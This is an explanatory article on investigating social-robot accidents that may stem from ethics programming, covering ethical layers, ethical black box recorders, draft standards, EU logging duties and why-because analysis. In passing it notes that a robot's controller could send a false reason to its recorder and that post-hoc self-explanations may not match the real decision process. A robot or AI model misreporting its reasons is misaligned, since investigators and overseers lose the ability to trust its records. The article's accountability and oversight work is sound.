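# Investigating robot accidents in which the robot's ethics programming may be at fault

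## What ethics programming is and how it can cause an accident

Ethics programming is the part of a robot's software, written or learned, that determines which harms, duties or interests take priority when the robot chooses an action. It matters most in social robots, which work among people in homes, hospitals and streets. When a social robot has an accident, investigators have to find out whether its ethics programming led it to choose badly or whether the cause was a sensor, a motor, human error or the way an organisation ran things. They take their methods from air and rail accident investigation and their subject from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines. Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories and staged exercises, and the closest real-world practice is the investigation of automated-vehicle crashes.

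In an imaginary case, a care robot is carrying a cup of tea through a house when its camera detects the resident walking towards an open cellar door. The robot is fast enough to get in her way, but it carries on with the tea, and she falls. Researchers have staged something close to this in a laboratory with two small robots.

Several explanations fit, and someone who saw only the fall could not tell which was right. The robot's software may have wrongly predicted that she would turn off towards her armchair, so that the ethics programming acted on false information (an input fault). The designers may have specified that her safety comes first, but a programmer's mistake may have reversed the comparison (an implementation fault). Or the software may have followed its written rules exactly, but the rules forbade the robot to hurt people and did not mention people it could save (a specification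 fault). A stuck wheel could also have caused the accident, and that would have nothing to do with ethics.

The incomplete rule is more plausible than it sounds. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the few systems that then reasoned explicitly about ethics and found that most could only veto or rank actions proposed by the rest of the software. Such a system cannot produce a rescue if nothing else in the robot proposes one.

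### Three forms of ethics programming

The easiest form of ethics programming to find is an explicit ethical layer, a separate software component that checks the robot's proposed actions against ethical rules and may replace them. Dennis and Fisher trace the idea to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. It vetoed any use of lethal force that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. A later version monitored conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and intervened when a conversation went badly.

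Rules of this kind can be plain enough for anyone to read and argue with. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine of them for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. One covers training sessions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it offers encouragement. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks the patient for input on a screen. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Later clauses override earlier ones. But the team also held that the robot's ordinary mission software, not its ethical rules, should handle severe physical problems, so the most serious decision about a patient is made outside the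 component labelled ethical.

Ordinary software contains value choices too, usually as numbers. A motion planner, the program that picks a robot's path, often gives each candidate path a penalty score and picks the path with the lowest. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how planners for automated vehicles can handle traffic rules that can be overridden. Breaking such a rule adds a penalty to the path's score, and the size of the penalty determines whether the rule outweighs other considerations. The planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) normally puts such large weights on prohibited areas that it treats them much like obstacles. When the vehicle's motion stops matching the reasons of the people it affects, the planner can temporarily lower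 those weights and search for a path through the prohibited area.

Suppose that stepping in to prevent a fall would cut the expected harm to the care robot's resident by an amount *H* and delay the tea by an amount *D*. A planner that multiplies these by weights *a* and *b* steps in only if *aH* > *bD*. With a small enough *a*, the robot puts making tea ahead of preventing falls, even though no programmer wrote that rule. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, similarly warns that a small change in the code, even a typo that the computer accepts, could completely reverse the priorities of a laboratory robot whose designers had attached numerical penalties to ethical breaches.

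In the remaining form, the priorities come out of training, and there may be no rule or single number to inspect. The designers still make moral choices when they set up the training. If they use reinforcement learning, for instance, they reward the system for some outcomes and penalise it for others. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that scoring outcomes in this way tends to build in consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that somebody also has to decide which features of the data the system uses, and that this decision is already, to some extent, a choice of moral theory.

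Recent robots that run on large AI models mostly belong in this category. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models further on examples of physical safety. Developers can also give such models written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested "constitutions", sets of written principles for a model to follow, and automatic amendments raised one constitution's alignment score on a safety benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%. Investigators can inspect the principles, but how the model applies them is a result of its training.

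One robot can combine these forms of ethics programming. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes safety reasoning in the model and separate low-level systems for tasks such as collision avoidance. An investigator who checks only the component labeled "ethics" may miss the decision that led to the accident.

### Inside an ethical layer

The explicit layer is still the best place to see how a decision comes about, because its parts are separate and its designers have described them. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes one built for the NAO, a small humanoid robot. A typical robot controller has three levels. The top level sets a goal (fetch the drink), the middle level breaks it into tasks (go to the fridge), and the bottom level turns tasks into motor commands. The ethical layer sits between the middle and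 bottom levels. It receives the proposed tasks, the current goal and the sensor data, and passes on the task it rates as most ethical, which the robot then carries out.

**Simulation.** The candidate tasks, which in this experiment were places to walk to, go first to a simulation module. The module simulates each task using a model of the robot's controller, a model of the person and a map of objects marked safe or dangerous. In its crude model of the person, she walks in a straight line towards some object, the object nearest to that line is her destination, and she does not know which objects are dangerous. For each task, the module calculates how near the person and the robot would each come to danger, and how far the robot would end up from its objective. If the robot would intercept the person, the module also calculates how far it must walk and how long it would wait for her to arrive.

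A resident who wanders in a curve would defeat this model. Every later step would then be sound reasoning about a wrong number.

In its first pass, the ethical decision module uses the numbers to check whether every proposed task leaves the person closer to danger than a set threshold. If so, it requests safer alternatives. If even one task looks safe enough for her, it sends no request.

**Planner.** The planner module receives that request and generates new tasks. It finds the earliest point on the person's predicted path that the robot can reach in time to intercept her, then adds two more points further along. The team kept the number small so that the robot would stay responsive. These three tasks go back through the simulation and join the original ones to form the option set, the actions that the robot compares. In the rescue experiments, the set had five options: two objects to walk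 to and three places to intercept the person.

The care robot could fail here in a way that is easy to overlook. If the check never fires, the robot never adds interception to its options, so it picks the tea even though the module that chooses among the options works perfectly. Bremner and colleagues concede that their method for generating new tasks suits their demonstration but does not generalise well.

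In the second pass of the ethical decision, the decision module compares all the available tasks using written rules in a fixed order of priority, then sends the highest-ranked one to the motors. The layer repeats the whole cycle about once a second.

The thresholds in these comparisons are as much a part of the ethics programming as the rules are, as Bremner and colleagues say. In most of their trials, a robot counted as in danger within 1 m of the hazardous object, and the software used a threshold of 1.5 m to allow for errors in the simulation. For the last trial, they reduced these distances to 0.5 m and 1 m and switched on extra rules about interception. The rescue still worked, but it happened much closer to the hazard. The trial shows that a robot can keep the same law about human safety and still let a person get much closer to harm, though it does not isolate the effect of the thresholds,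 because the extra rules also contributed.

**Recorder.** The last module, an ethical black box, receives the outputs of the other three and stores time-stamped sensor data, actuator data and decisions in a log for investigators to read. The draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot alter what the robot does.

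The team used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction, as the robot's rules. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The team chose the laws as a test code because they are familiar and simple, and gave them no special standing. They noted, for example, that the laws don't determine whom to save when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

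The trials took place in a laboratory under easy conditions. The arena measured 3 m by 2.5 m. A second robot stood in for the person and walked at about 2 cm a second, half the speed of its rescuer. The rescuer received the position of everything in the arena from a four-camera tracking system, and the experimenters had already marked one of two objects as dangerous. A care robot in a cluttered house would have to work out most of this information itself. In the trials, the rescuer left its own route and got in the other robot's way, although it arrived from the side because its simulation had misjudged walking times. Each published result is a single trial that the team calls representative.

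### The promise of "exactly why"

Two years before those trials, Charisi and colleagues described how such a recorder could help investigate accidents that "a fault or deficiency in the robot's ethics programming" might have caused. They argued that if the recorder stored the sequence of internal states of the ethical reasoning in the moments before the accident, an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". Knowing this would help settle who is accountable and how to upgrade the robot's ethics. Whether the claim is true is the central question for anyone investigating such an accident.

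The 2017 paper was a proposal that philosophers and engineers wrote after a week-long seminar. They did not test a recorder, and they left open what data it should store, how often and over what period. Bremner and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2017 paper, later provided some support for the idea. They reconstructed the decision in each of their trials directly from the log, including which rule had fired and how the options had scored. An outsider investigating an unexplained injury would have a harder job, because Bremner and colleagues had built the system themselves and were reading its log after trials in which it had behaved correctly.

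The claim also depends on the form that the ethics programming takes. It fits an explicit layer well. It is harder to apply to a weight or a threshold, because the log could show that the software applied a limit of 1.5 m, but the engineer's reason for choosing 1.5 m would be in a design document or not recorded at all. The claim looks weaker still for learned behaviour. Charisi and colleagues, who made the claim, themselves warn that any explanation of a sufficiently complex learned system that a person can follow will be a partly inaccurate simplification or simply false. Calling a decision "incorrect" also requires somebody else to establish that the robot should have preferred something different, since the internal states show only what it did prefer.

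### What counts as an accident, and what investigators ask

An accident is an event that ends in harm. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a near miss as an event with no adverse outcome in which somebody nevertheless detects a failure that matters for safety. If the resident happens to stop at the cellar door, the care robot has had a near miss, but its software has the same defect that would have let her fall. Harm from social robots need not be physical, and the paper includes deception, over-reliance on the robot and violations of privacy or dignity.

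A robot's failure to act can also count as an accident. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls while reaching for a high cupboard and her assistance robot fails to call for help. They treat the fall, which the robot did not cause, as one accident and the failure to call for help as another.

Any accident investigation, on their account, has three questions to answer:

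- What happened?
- Why did it happen, and what does that reveal about weaknesses in the design and operation of the system?
- How can people change the system to prevent similar events?

A safety investigation aims to learn from an accident, so it normally stays separate from any proceedings that assign blame or liability. In the care robot's case, investigators establish what happened with a timeline of the resident's walk and the robot's movements. They consider ethics programming only when they ask why it happened, and they weigh it against every other possible cause.

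Investigators explained a staged robot accident without needing to examine any ethical rules. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, held in February 2024, in which volunteers acted out a warehouse accident where a worker in a powered exoskeleton dropped a box on his face. Two volunteer investigators, who had been told only what type of robot was involved, interviewed the witnesses and read the recorder's data. They found that the device had lost all power. Their recommendations included a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load and stricter rules about supervision.

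### Robots in use in 2025 and 2026

Explicit ethical rules for robots still seem to be at the research stage. De Sanctis and colleagues describe the implementation and testing of such rules as largely unexplored, and they ran their own nine rules in simulation and in a proof of concept on a real robot. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) reports that software for weighing users' conflicting requests gave the expected answer in all 90 test cases, which used a simulated robot and ten fictional users. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) presents its governor for a robot arm as filling a gap in research. None of these systems is a product used in a home. This evidence comes only from research papers, though, and manufacturers' documents could contain a counterexample.

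Automated vehicles come closest to being legally required to have such priorities. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), German law requires an autonomous driving system that cannot avoid all harm to consider the importance of the legal interests at stake, with human life ranked highest. Investigators cannot tell from the statute whether a given car implements this priority as a rule, a weight or a learned behavior.

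A search of one preprint archive for robot accident investigations found only fictional and staged cases, and so none that blamed explicit ethical rules for a real accident. This is weak evidence that no such finding exists, because the search did not cover news reports or the files of bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has investigated crashes of Tesla and Uber vehicles. Companies also conduct many investigations internally, and outsiders may never see the results. Winfield and colleagues learned only from the national press that a shopping-mall security robot had bruised a child's leg.

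## What the robot must record

After the resident's fall, investigators can measure the hallway, interview her and test the robot's wheels. They can find out which actions the robot was comparing as she walked towards the cellar only if a device recorded them at the time. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed such a recorder, modelled on the aircraft flight data recorder, and doubted that robots would win public trust without one.

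Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958, according to Winfield and colleagues' 2022 draft standard for robots. Early recorders stored data such as the pilots' control movements. A modern recorder stores more than 1,000 kinds of data, including autopilot settings such as the selected heading and altitude. Those settings are probably the closest thing in aviation to a record of ethics programming, since they show what the crew had asked the aircraft to do. A robot chooses many of its actions without a crew, so its recorder also has to store its decisions and, ideally, the reasons for them.

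Winfield and colleagues hope that the stored data will also let a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" They admit in a footnote that the robot's controller would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the rule that data may flow only from the robot to the recorder. A one-way recorder also cannot check what it receives, so if the controller sends a false reason for a decision, the recorder stores it.

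So far, the evidence about these recorders comes from laboratories and staged exercises. Alan Winfield's Robohub post *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that his project built and tested model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. It also calls the draft standard incomplete because the standard covers only the data and their format.

### The 2022 draft standard

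The draft defines three types of record. A single metadata record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. A single "data data" record works as an index, listing the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. The remaining space holds robot data records, which contain the readings and decisions.

The recorder holds a fixed number of robot data records. Once it is full, it writes each new record over the oldest one, so it always holds the most recent records. The draft describes no trigger that would stop this after an accident. A robot that keeps moving around the house after the fall will keep overwriting old records until somebody switches it off.

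A robot data record can include:

- the battery level and the Wi-Fi status
- the position that the software demanded from each motor and the position that the motor reached
- readings from touch, infrared, movement and temperature sensors
- sound clips and camera images
- text commands from the user and the robot's replies
- a decision and the reason for it

All of these are optional. The only compulsory fields are the record's size, date, time and checksum (a short code computed from the contents to detect errors), and the time on the robot's own clock. A recorder that stored nothing else would technically comply with the draft. The draft's own sample record omits the robot's clock time, even though that field is compulsory.

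The decision field contains a four-digit code followed by a line of text. In the sample record, a robot turns left to avoid something on its right, and the field contains the code 0020 and the text "obstacle detected". The manufacturer or operator chooses what each code means, and the text may be blank. The draft reserves no field for the internal states of ethical reasoning, which Charisi and colleagues had wanted a recorder to store. Manufacturers could record those states in fields that the draft lets them define, but different manufacturers would probably do so in different ways.

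The suggested timing is also coarse for this purpose. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten. A resident walking at one metre a second could cross the hallway between two pictures. The ethical layer that Bremner and colleagues built makes a decision about once a second, so recording its decisions every two seconds, the default for motors, would miss about half of them. Developers can record more often, and the draft specifies that the recorder stores events such as user commands when they happen.

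### What an ethics investigation needs

A broken motor shows up in the difference between its demanded and actual positions, which the draft handles well. But a robot can also make a bad decision when its motor data show no fault. The table lists what an investigator would need to examine such a decision, with invented examples from the care robot's case.

| Information | Example | Place in the 2022 draft |
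|---|---|---|
| Software and rule version | The danger threshold was 1.5 m that day | Optional field for the robot's version, none for its rules |
| User settings | The resident had asked the robot to keep its distance | None |
| Beliefs | The software placed her in the hall, heading for her armchair | Raw sensor readings only |
| Option set | Carry the tea or wait | None |
| Predicted outcomes | She would end up 3 m from the stairs | None |
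| Rule that fired | "Obey orders" | Optional line of text |
| Overrides | The ethical layer replaced "carry the tea" with "wait" | User's text commands, but no field for one part of the software overruling another |
| Clock offsets | The robot's clock ran four seconds fast | Robot's clock and recorder's clock only |

The robot must record its user settings, which are easy to forget. If the resident had told the robot to stay out of her way, it might have failed to step in front of her because it was following that instruction, and investigators would have to ask whether the instruction should apply in an emergency. Without a record of the setting, they might mistake a deliberate design choice for a defect.

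The version matters because software changes after sale. The draft allows only one metadata record, so if an update changed the version number in it, readings from before the update would appear under the new version. An investigator could judge a decision made on Tuesday by rules that the robot received on Wednesday. Storing a version number with each decision would prevent this and take only a few bytes.

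A robot in a modern home may also rely on external sensors. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned a staged accident with a care robot and listed the data that its recorder would probably need: smart-home data about the user's position and condition, video, voice recordings of conversations with the robot, the robot's operating mode, and the user's status as the robot perceived it. The last item records what the robot believed, which the draft standard does not cover. Winkle and colleagues had not yet run the exercise, so the list is an informed guess at what investigators would ask for.

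When several devices keep logs, small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a sensor on the cellar door logged it opening at 15:00:10, and the robot logged its decision to carry on with the tea at 15:00:12. The robot would seem to have ignored an open door, but if its clock was four seconds fast, it made the decision at 15:00:08, before the door opened. The draft's two clock fields would reveal a difference between the robot's clock and its recorder's, but investigators would still need to compare both with the door sensor's clock.

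### How much storage this takes

Decision records take little storage. If each record takes 200 bytes and the robot writes ten a second, a day's records take 200 × 10 × 86,400 bytes, or about 173 MB. One 50 KB image a second takes about 4.3 GB a day, 25 times as much. These sizes are invented but plausible for a small robot. The draft would double the 4.3 GB, because it stores images as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte.

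A 64 GB memory card could hold about a year of these decision records. If it also stored the images at their original size, it would fill up in two weeks, and each new image would then overwrite the equivalent of 250 decision records. A manufacturer could avoid this by storing the images separately and overwriting them sooner.

Two weeks of records may be enough to investigate a fall, provided that someone secures the recorder promptly, but would be too little for some other harms that count as robot accidents. A resident who gradually becomes too dependent on the robot might show no sign of it for months, and by then the recorder would have overwritten the robot's early decisions that encouraged her dependence.

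### What standards and laws require

Cars already carry two kinds of recorder that could serve as models. An event data recorder stores a short stretch of driving data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving records when the automation was in control and when it signalled the driver to take over. Neither device records how the planner weighed a pedestrian's safety against the passenger's comfort. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes real driverless cars that carried only simple event data recorders. Investigators could tell from the data what had gone wrong but not why.

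The most relevant technical standard is IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, which IEEE (2022) published in March 2022. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft version, which set separate levels of transparency for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For investigators, the levels for robots were, in brief:

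1. The robot has a device that records and plays back the situation around it before and during an accident.
2. It keeps a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs.
3. The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log also includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers give investigators tools for visualising the log.

Each level includes the ones below it. Most of what an ethics investigator needs is recorded only from level 4 up. The engineering also gets harder at level 4, because the recorder needs access to parts of the control system that robots do not normally expose to outside software. Even at that level, a recorder would seem to satisfy the wording by giving a one-line reason for the chosen action, without listing the actions the robot rejected.

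A robot can comply with the draft standard without a recorder. It has to reach level 1 for only one of the five groups, and level 1 for users is a manual that explains how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want developers to state the level for every group. They illustrate the choice of level with a fictional company that makes cleaning robots for hospitals. The company settles for level 3, which does not require recording the robot's reasons, because its robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The case for stopping there would be much weaker for a care robot that has to choose between the tea and the resident.

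Standards like this are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the European Union, two laws will require some logging.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires control systems to support a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, which must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines must also be able to identify the software they need to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to their software, legitimate or not. This would partly solve the version problem for investigators.

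A further duty covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions, and the data must last for one year after collection. This sounds close to an ethical black box, but it leaves several gaps:

- On a plain reading, a fixed set of handwritten ethical rules does not evolve, so the duty would not cover an ethical layer of the kind that is easiest to log.
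- The duty concerns systems that perform a safety function, meaning a protective measure against some risk. A module that stops the robot when it touches someone clearly qualifies. The planner that ranks tea against a possible fall might not, although it could contain the decision that mattered.
- The regulation excludes many household appliances, so a care robot's legal category could determine whether any of this applies to it.
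- The data exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine conforms to the regulation. The clause gives an independent safety investigator no right to read them. (Whether a court could obtain them is a separate matter, which belongs with accountability.)

Manufacturers do not have to comply with the requirements until 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from a maker of safety equipment.

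The EU's AI Act also contains logging duties for high-risk AI systems, but amendments in July 2026 changed how those duties will apply to robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex covering products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's main technical requirements for high-risk systems and its Article 19, on logs, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission writes them, nobody can say whether they will close the gaps. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as now being the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

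The amendments could also make it harder to bring ethics programming under the rules. According to their preamble, an AI system meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function, and a manufacturer could describe the tea planner that way. But the amended definition of a safety component also includes a component whose failure endangers people's health or safety, and the resident's lawyer would presumably rely on this.

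For high-risk systems that stay directly under the AI Act, the logging duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Models already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Separate rules cover systems that public authorities use. Investigators may therefore meet robots without the required logs well into the 2030s. None of these EU duties yet applies to an accident in October 2026, so what investigators find depends on what the manufacturer chose to store.

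### Privacy, tampering and control of the data

A recorder that satisfied Winkle and colleagues' list would also keep an old woman under continuous surveillance in her home. In their paper on the IEEE standard, Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency conflicts with privacy, and they recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide how much transparency a particular robot needs. Their hospital cleaning robot records no personal data and has visible signs showing where its sensors are. For a medical system, they describe a check that the software encrypts patient information and shares it only with a limited list of providers.

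The cleaning robot's solution does not work as well for the care robot, because images are often the only independent check on the software's estimate of the resident's position. Storing the estimate and discarding the images would protect the resident's privacy, but it could hide an input fault. If the software placed her in the hall when she was already on the cellar stairs, the log would show a sensible decision based on a false position, and investigators could not see the error. Keeping images for a few days and decisions for a year is a reasonable compromise, though it works only if someone notices the accident before the images are deleted.

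Deletion raises a similar problem. Winfield and colleagues imagine a robot teddy bear whose manual shows parents how to check that personal data has been deleted. Parents should be able to delete this data, but if they do so after an accident, they could unknowingly destroy evidence.

The draft standard for social robots offers little protection against deliberate tampering. Its checksum is a non-cryptographic hash, so anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum to match. A stronger design would have the recorder sign each record with a secret key and include in it a code derived from the previous record, so that changing or removing a record would leave a mismatch. The key would have to be kept from the manufacturer, which may have the most to gain from editing the records. Even then, a valid signature would prove only that nobody had altered the record since the recorder wrote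 it.

Manufacturers also control whether anyone else can understand the data. They choose what the decision codes mean and what goes in the free fields, and they often decide whether outsiders see the log. For the driverless cars that the IEEE Standards Association describes, investigators often had the data because companies shared it voluntarily. An open standard, free to read and implement, would help investigators read the format, but they would still need a list of what each company's codes mean. A regulator could require manufacturers to deposit that list, along with each version of the rules, before a robot goes on sale.

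### Checking whether a log is good enough

Before investigators spend weeks on a log, they can check whether it could answer their question. They write down the ethical question and the competing explanations, then look for a recorded value that would differ depending on which explanation is true. If they find none, they cannot settle the question from the log, however large it is.

Investigators might ask whether the care robot put the tea ahead of the resident's safety. If it wrongly predicted that she would turn towards her armchair, the predicted distance between her and the stairs would be large. If it predicted the danger but still ranked the tea higher, the predicted distance would be small and the option set would include moving in front of her. If it predicted the danger but never generated a rescue, the option set would contain no such action. A log with only camera images, wheel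 positions and the line "0031: continue task" could be identical in all three cases.

A log that passes this test can still be incomplete. The recorder may have overwritten the relevant minutes, or some sensor data may be missing, as happened in the staged exoskeleton accident. Investigators need to be especially careful with blank entries when the complaint is that the robot failed to act. An empty decision field may mean that the robot evaluated no options, or that it evaluated and rejected a rescue but the recorder didn't store the decision. A recorder can remove this ambiguity by writing an entry for every decision cycle, even when the robot carries on as before.

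If the log falls short, investigators may still find the answer by reading design documents and questioning the engineers. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, who worked on the ethical black box, intended its data for use within a wider investigation. But no witness can supply the robot's option set at a given second. Manufacturers could test whether the log captures this before a robot goes on sale. They could stage the fall with a dummy, plant one of the three faults in the software, and give the log to someone who did not build the robot. If that person cannot identify the fault, the log needs more fields.

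## Reconstructing the events

Paramedics, neighbours and relatives usually reach an injured resident long before investigators do, and they may push the robot aside, unplug it or wipe it clean. Reconstruction therefore begins with preserving the remaining evidence. The 2020 framework by Winfield and colleagues divides an investigation into four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and putting remedies in place. It covers interviews and causal analysis in some detail but omits freezing the software version and aligning the clocks, which matter a great deal when investigators suspect the software.

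### Securing the scene, the robot and its software

Investigators photograph the room and the robot where it stands, then cut its network connection so that no update or remote command can change it. Deciding when to switch it off is harder, because doing so stops the recorder from overwriting old records but can erase the robot's working memory, which may hold data the recorder never stored. The timing depends on the recorder's capacity. Winfield and colleagues note that an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's event data recorder as little as 30 seconds. If the robot's recorder holds a day of data, investigators can copy the working memory first, but if it holds only half a minute, whoever finds the robot has to switch it off, and the manual should tell them how.

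Investigators freeze the software by copying everything that could have shaped the decision: the program, the ethical rules, any trained model, the thresholds and the user's settings. They seal the original and work on the copy. They also compute a code from each file's contents (a cryptographic hash) and compare it with the code for the version the manufacturer released. A mismatch points to tampering, a failed update or a local change. If part of the software runs on the manufacturer's servers, investigators need to ask the company promptly to preserve it, because the company could replace it within days.

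### Witnesses and the log

Some of the most useful witnesses did not see the accident. In the fictional case of Rose, an elderly woman whose robot did not call for help after she fell, the investigators interview the neighbour who found her, a paramedic, the manager of her retirement complex, the cleaner and Rose herself. The cleaner left before the fall and noticed nothing odd about the robot. But she describes routinely wiping it all over with disinfectant, which is probably why its sensors were failing.

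Witnesses also tend to describe robots as if they were people or animals. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that investigators expect to hear a robot called shy or odd, although it would be surprising to hear a pilot call the flight controls aggressive. Such descriptions matter more when investigators suspect the ethics programming than when they suspect a mechanical part such as a wheel. "The robot ignored her", for example, implies that the robot had detected her and put something else first. Investigators can instead ask which way the robot was facing, whether it slowed down and what it said aloud.

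Any explanation the robot gives of its own behaviour also needs checking. Salvini and colleagues warn that an explanation generated afterwards may not match the process that produced the decision, and that judges may trust it too readily because it comes from a machine. They want investigators to always be able to extract the raw data.

It is less clear whether to read the log before or after the interviews. Winfield and colleagues report that the two investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident interviewed the witnesses first, but later wished they had started with the log so that they could have asked more pointed questions. The investigators also saw a danger in starting with the log, because it is persuasive but records only part of what happened. A sensible compromise is to copy the log at once but leave it unread until each witness has given an uninterrupted account, then return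 to them with specific questions.

### Putting everything on one timeline

To align two clocks, investigators look for events that both devices recorded, such as a spoken command that reached the robot and a smart speaker. Suppose the robot's clock was 3.0 seconds ahead of the home's central hub at 14:00 and 4.2 seconds ahead at 16:00. It was gaining 0.6 seconds an hour, so investigators would subtract 3.6 seconds from the time of anything the robot logged around 15:00. This correction assumes the clock drifted steadily. If a robot sets its clock over the network, the clock may jump to a new time whenever the robot reconnects, and Rose's robot kept losing its connection. In a case like hers, investigators would need shared events from before and after each lost connection.

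Each entry in the timeline needs a corrected time, a margin of error and a source. If two events are closer together than the margin of error, investigators cannot be sure which came first.

The order of events can change what kind of accident it was. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes online interviews with volunteers who played witnesses to a variant of Rose's accident. The researchers did this partly because it was quicker and less likely to distress anyone than staging the accident. In their version, Rose also has bruises on her legs that fit a collision with the robot, which is rolling back and forth beside her. The collision may have caused her fall if it happened first, but not if it happened afterwards.

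### Who belongs on the team

Winfield and colleagues would appoint an independent lead investigator with experience of accidents, and independent experts on human-robot interaction and on robot hardware and software. They would add a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. Some cases would also need a specialist such as a child psychologist.

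The manager and the manufacturer's engineer know things that nobody else does, but their employers may be at fault. In Rose's case, the retirement complex had ordered the disinfecting, so a manager on the team would have helped judge her own organisation. It would be safer to let such people supply data and check facts without giving them a say in the conclusions.

The list does not include an ethicist, which is probably right for most accidents. An ethicist who joins on the first day may look for an ethical mistake when the cause is a flat battery. The team needs an ethicist once the timeline shows that the robot understood the scene roughly correctly and could have acted more safely but didn't. Somebody then has to judge whether the robot's choice was wrong, and engineering cannot settle that. If the harm is not physical, the ethicist should be there from the start, because even deciding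 whether a resident's dependence on her robot counts as an accident is partly a moral judgement.

It is also unclear who would assemble the team. Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch for social robots. They doubted that the regulators who might receive a report, such as the Health and Safety Executive, had the expertise to investigate.

### Why-because analysis

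A timeline puts events in order without showing which of them mattered. For that, Winfield and colleagues adopt why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed. It produces a why-because graph, a diagram of causes with the accident at the top. The flow chart in RVS's *Perform WBA*, from Ladkin's research group at Bielefeld University, runs roughly as follows:

1. Read the evidence and pick out every statement about the course of events.
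2. Split the statements into single events and set aside anything that is only presumed.
3. Number the remaining facts and note the source of each.
4. Write down pairs of causes and effects (the why-because list) and check them.
5. Put the accident at the top of the graph and draw every necessary cause beneath it.
6. Do the same for each of those causes, until the graph is detailed enough.

Every link must pass a counterfactual test. If the effect would still have happened without the cause, investigators remove the link. A one-page guide by Sanders adds a test for missing causes, in which investigators check whether the effect has to follow when all the listed causes are present. Standing on a chair passes the counterfactual test as a cause of Rose's fall. It fails the second test on its own, because most people who stand on chairs do not fall, so the graph also needs her slip. Investigators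 apply both tests to small pieces of the graph, and if every piece passes, the whole graph does too. They can also prove a graph correct in formal logic, though RVS concedes that most users feel no need to.

The graph can include "unevents", things that should have happened but did not, such as a robot raising the alarm. Countless things did not happen before any accident, so an unevent belongs in the graph only if something created the expectation, such as a design document or a promise to the user. For example, "The robot did not block her way to the cellar" is an unevent only if the robot ought to have blocked it. If the designers' rules don't cover rescues, an investigator who adds that unevent has already taken a position on the ethics. Writing the source of the expectation beside each unevent ("design specification", "the team's own judgement") would at least make that position visible.

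*Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (Ladkin, 2005) discusses the claim that the method is objective, in the sense that different groups will reach more or less the same causal conclusions, and proposes ways to compare their graphs to test this. The claim does not cover disagreements about how to describe the facts. Those disagreements are likely to be the important ones in an ethics case, since two groups could accept every sensor reading and still differ over what the robot should have done.

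### Rose's accident

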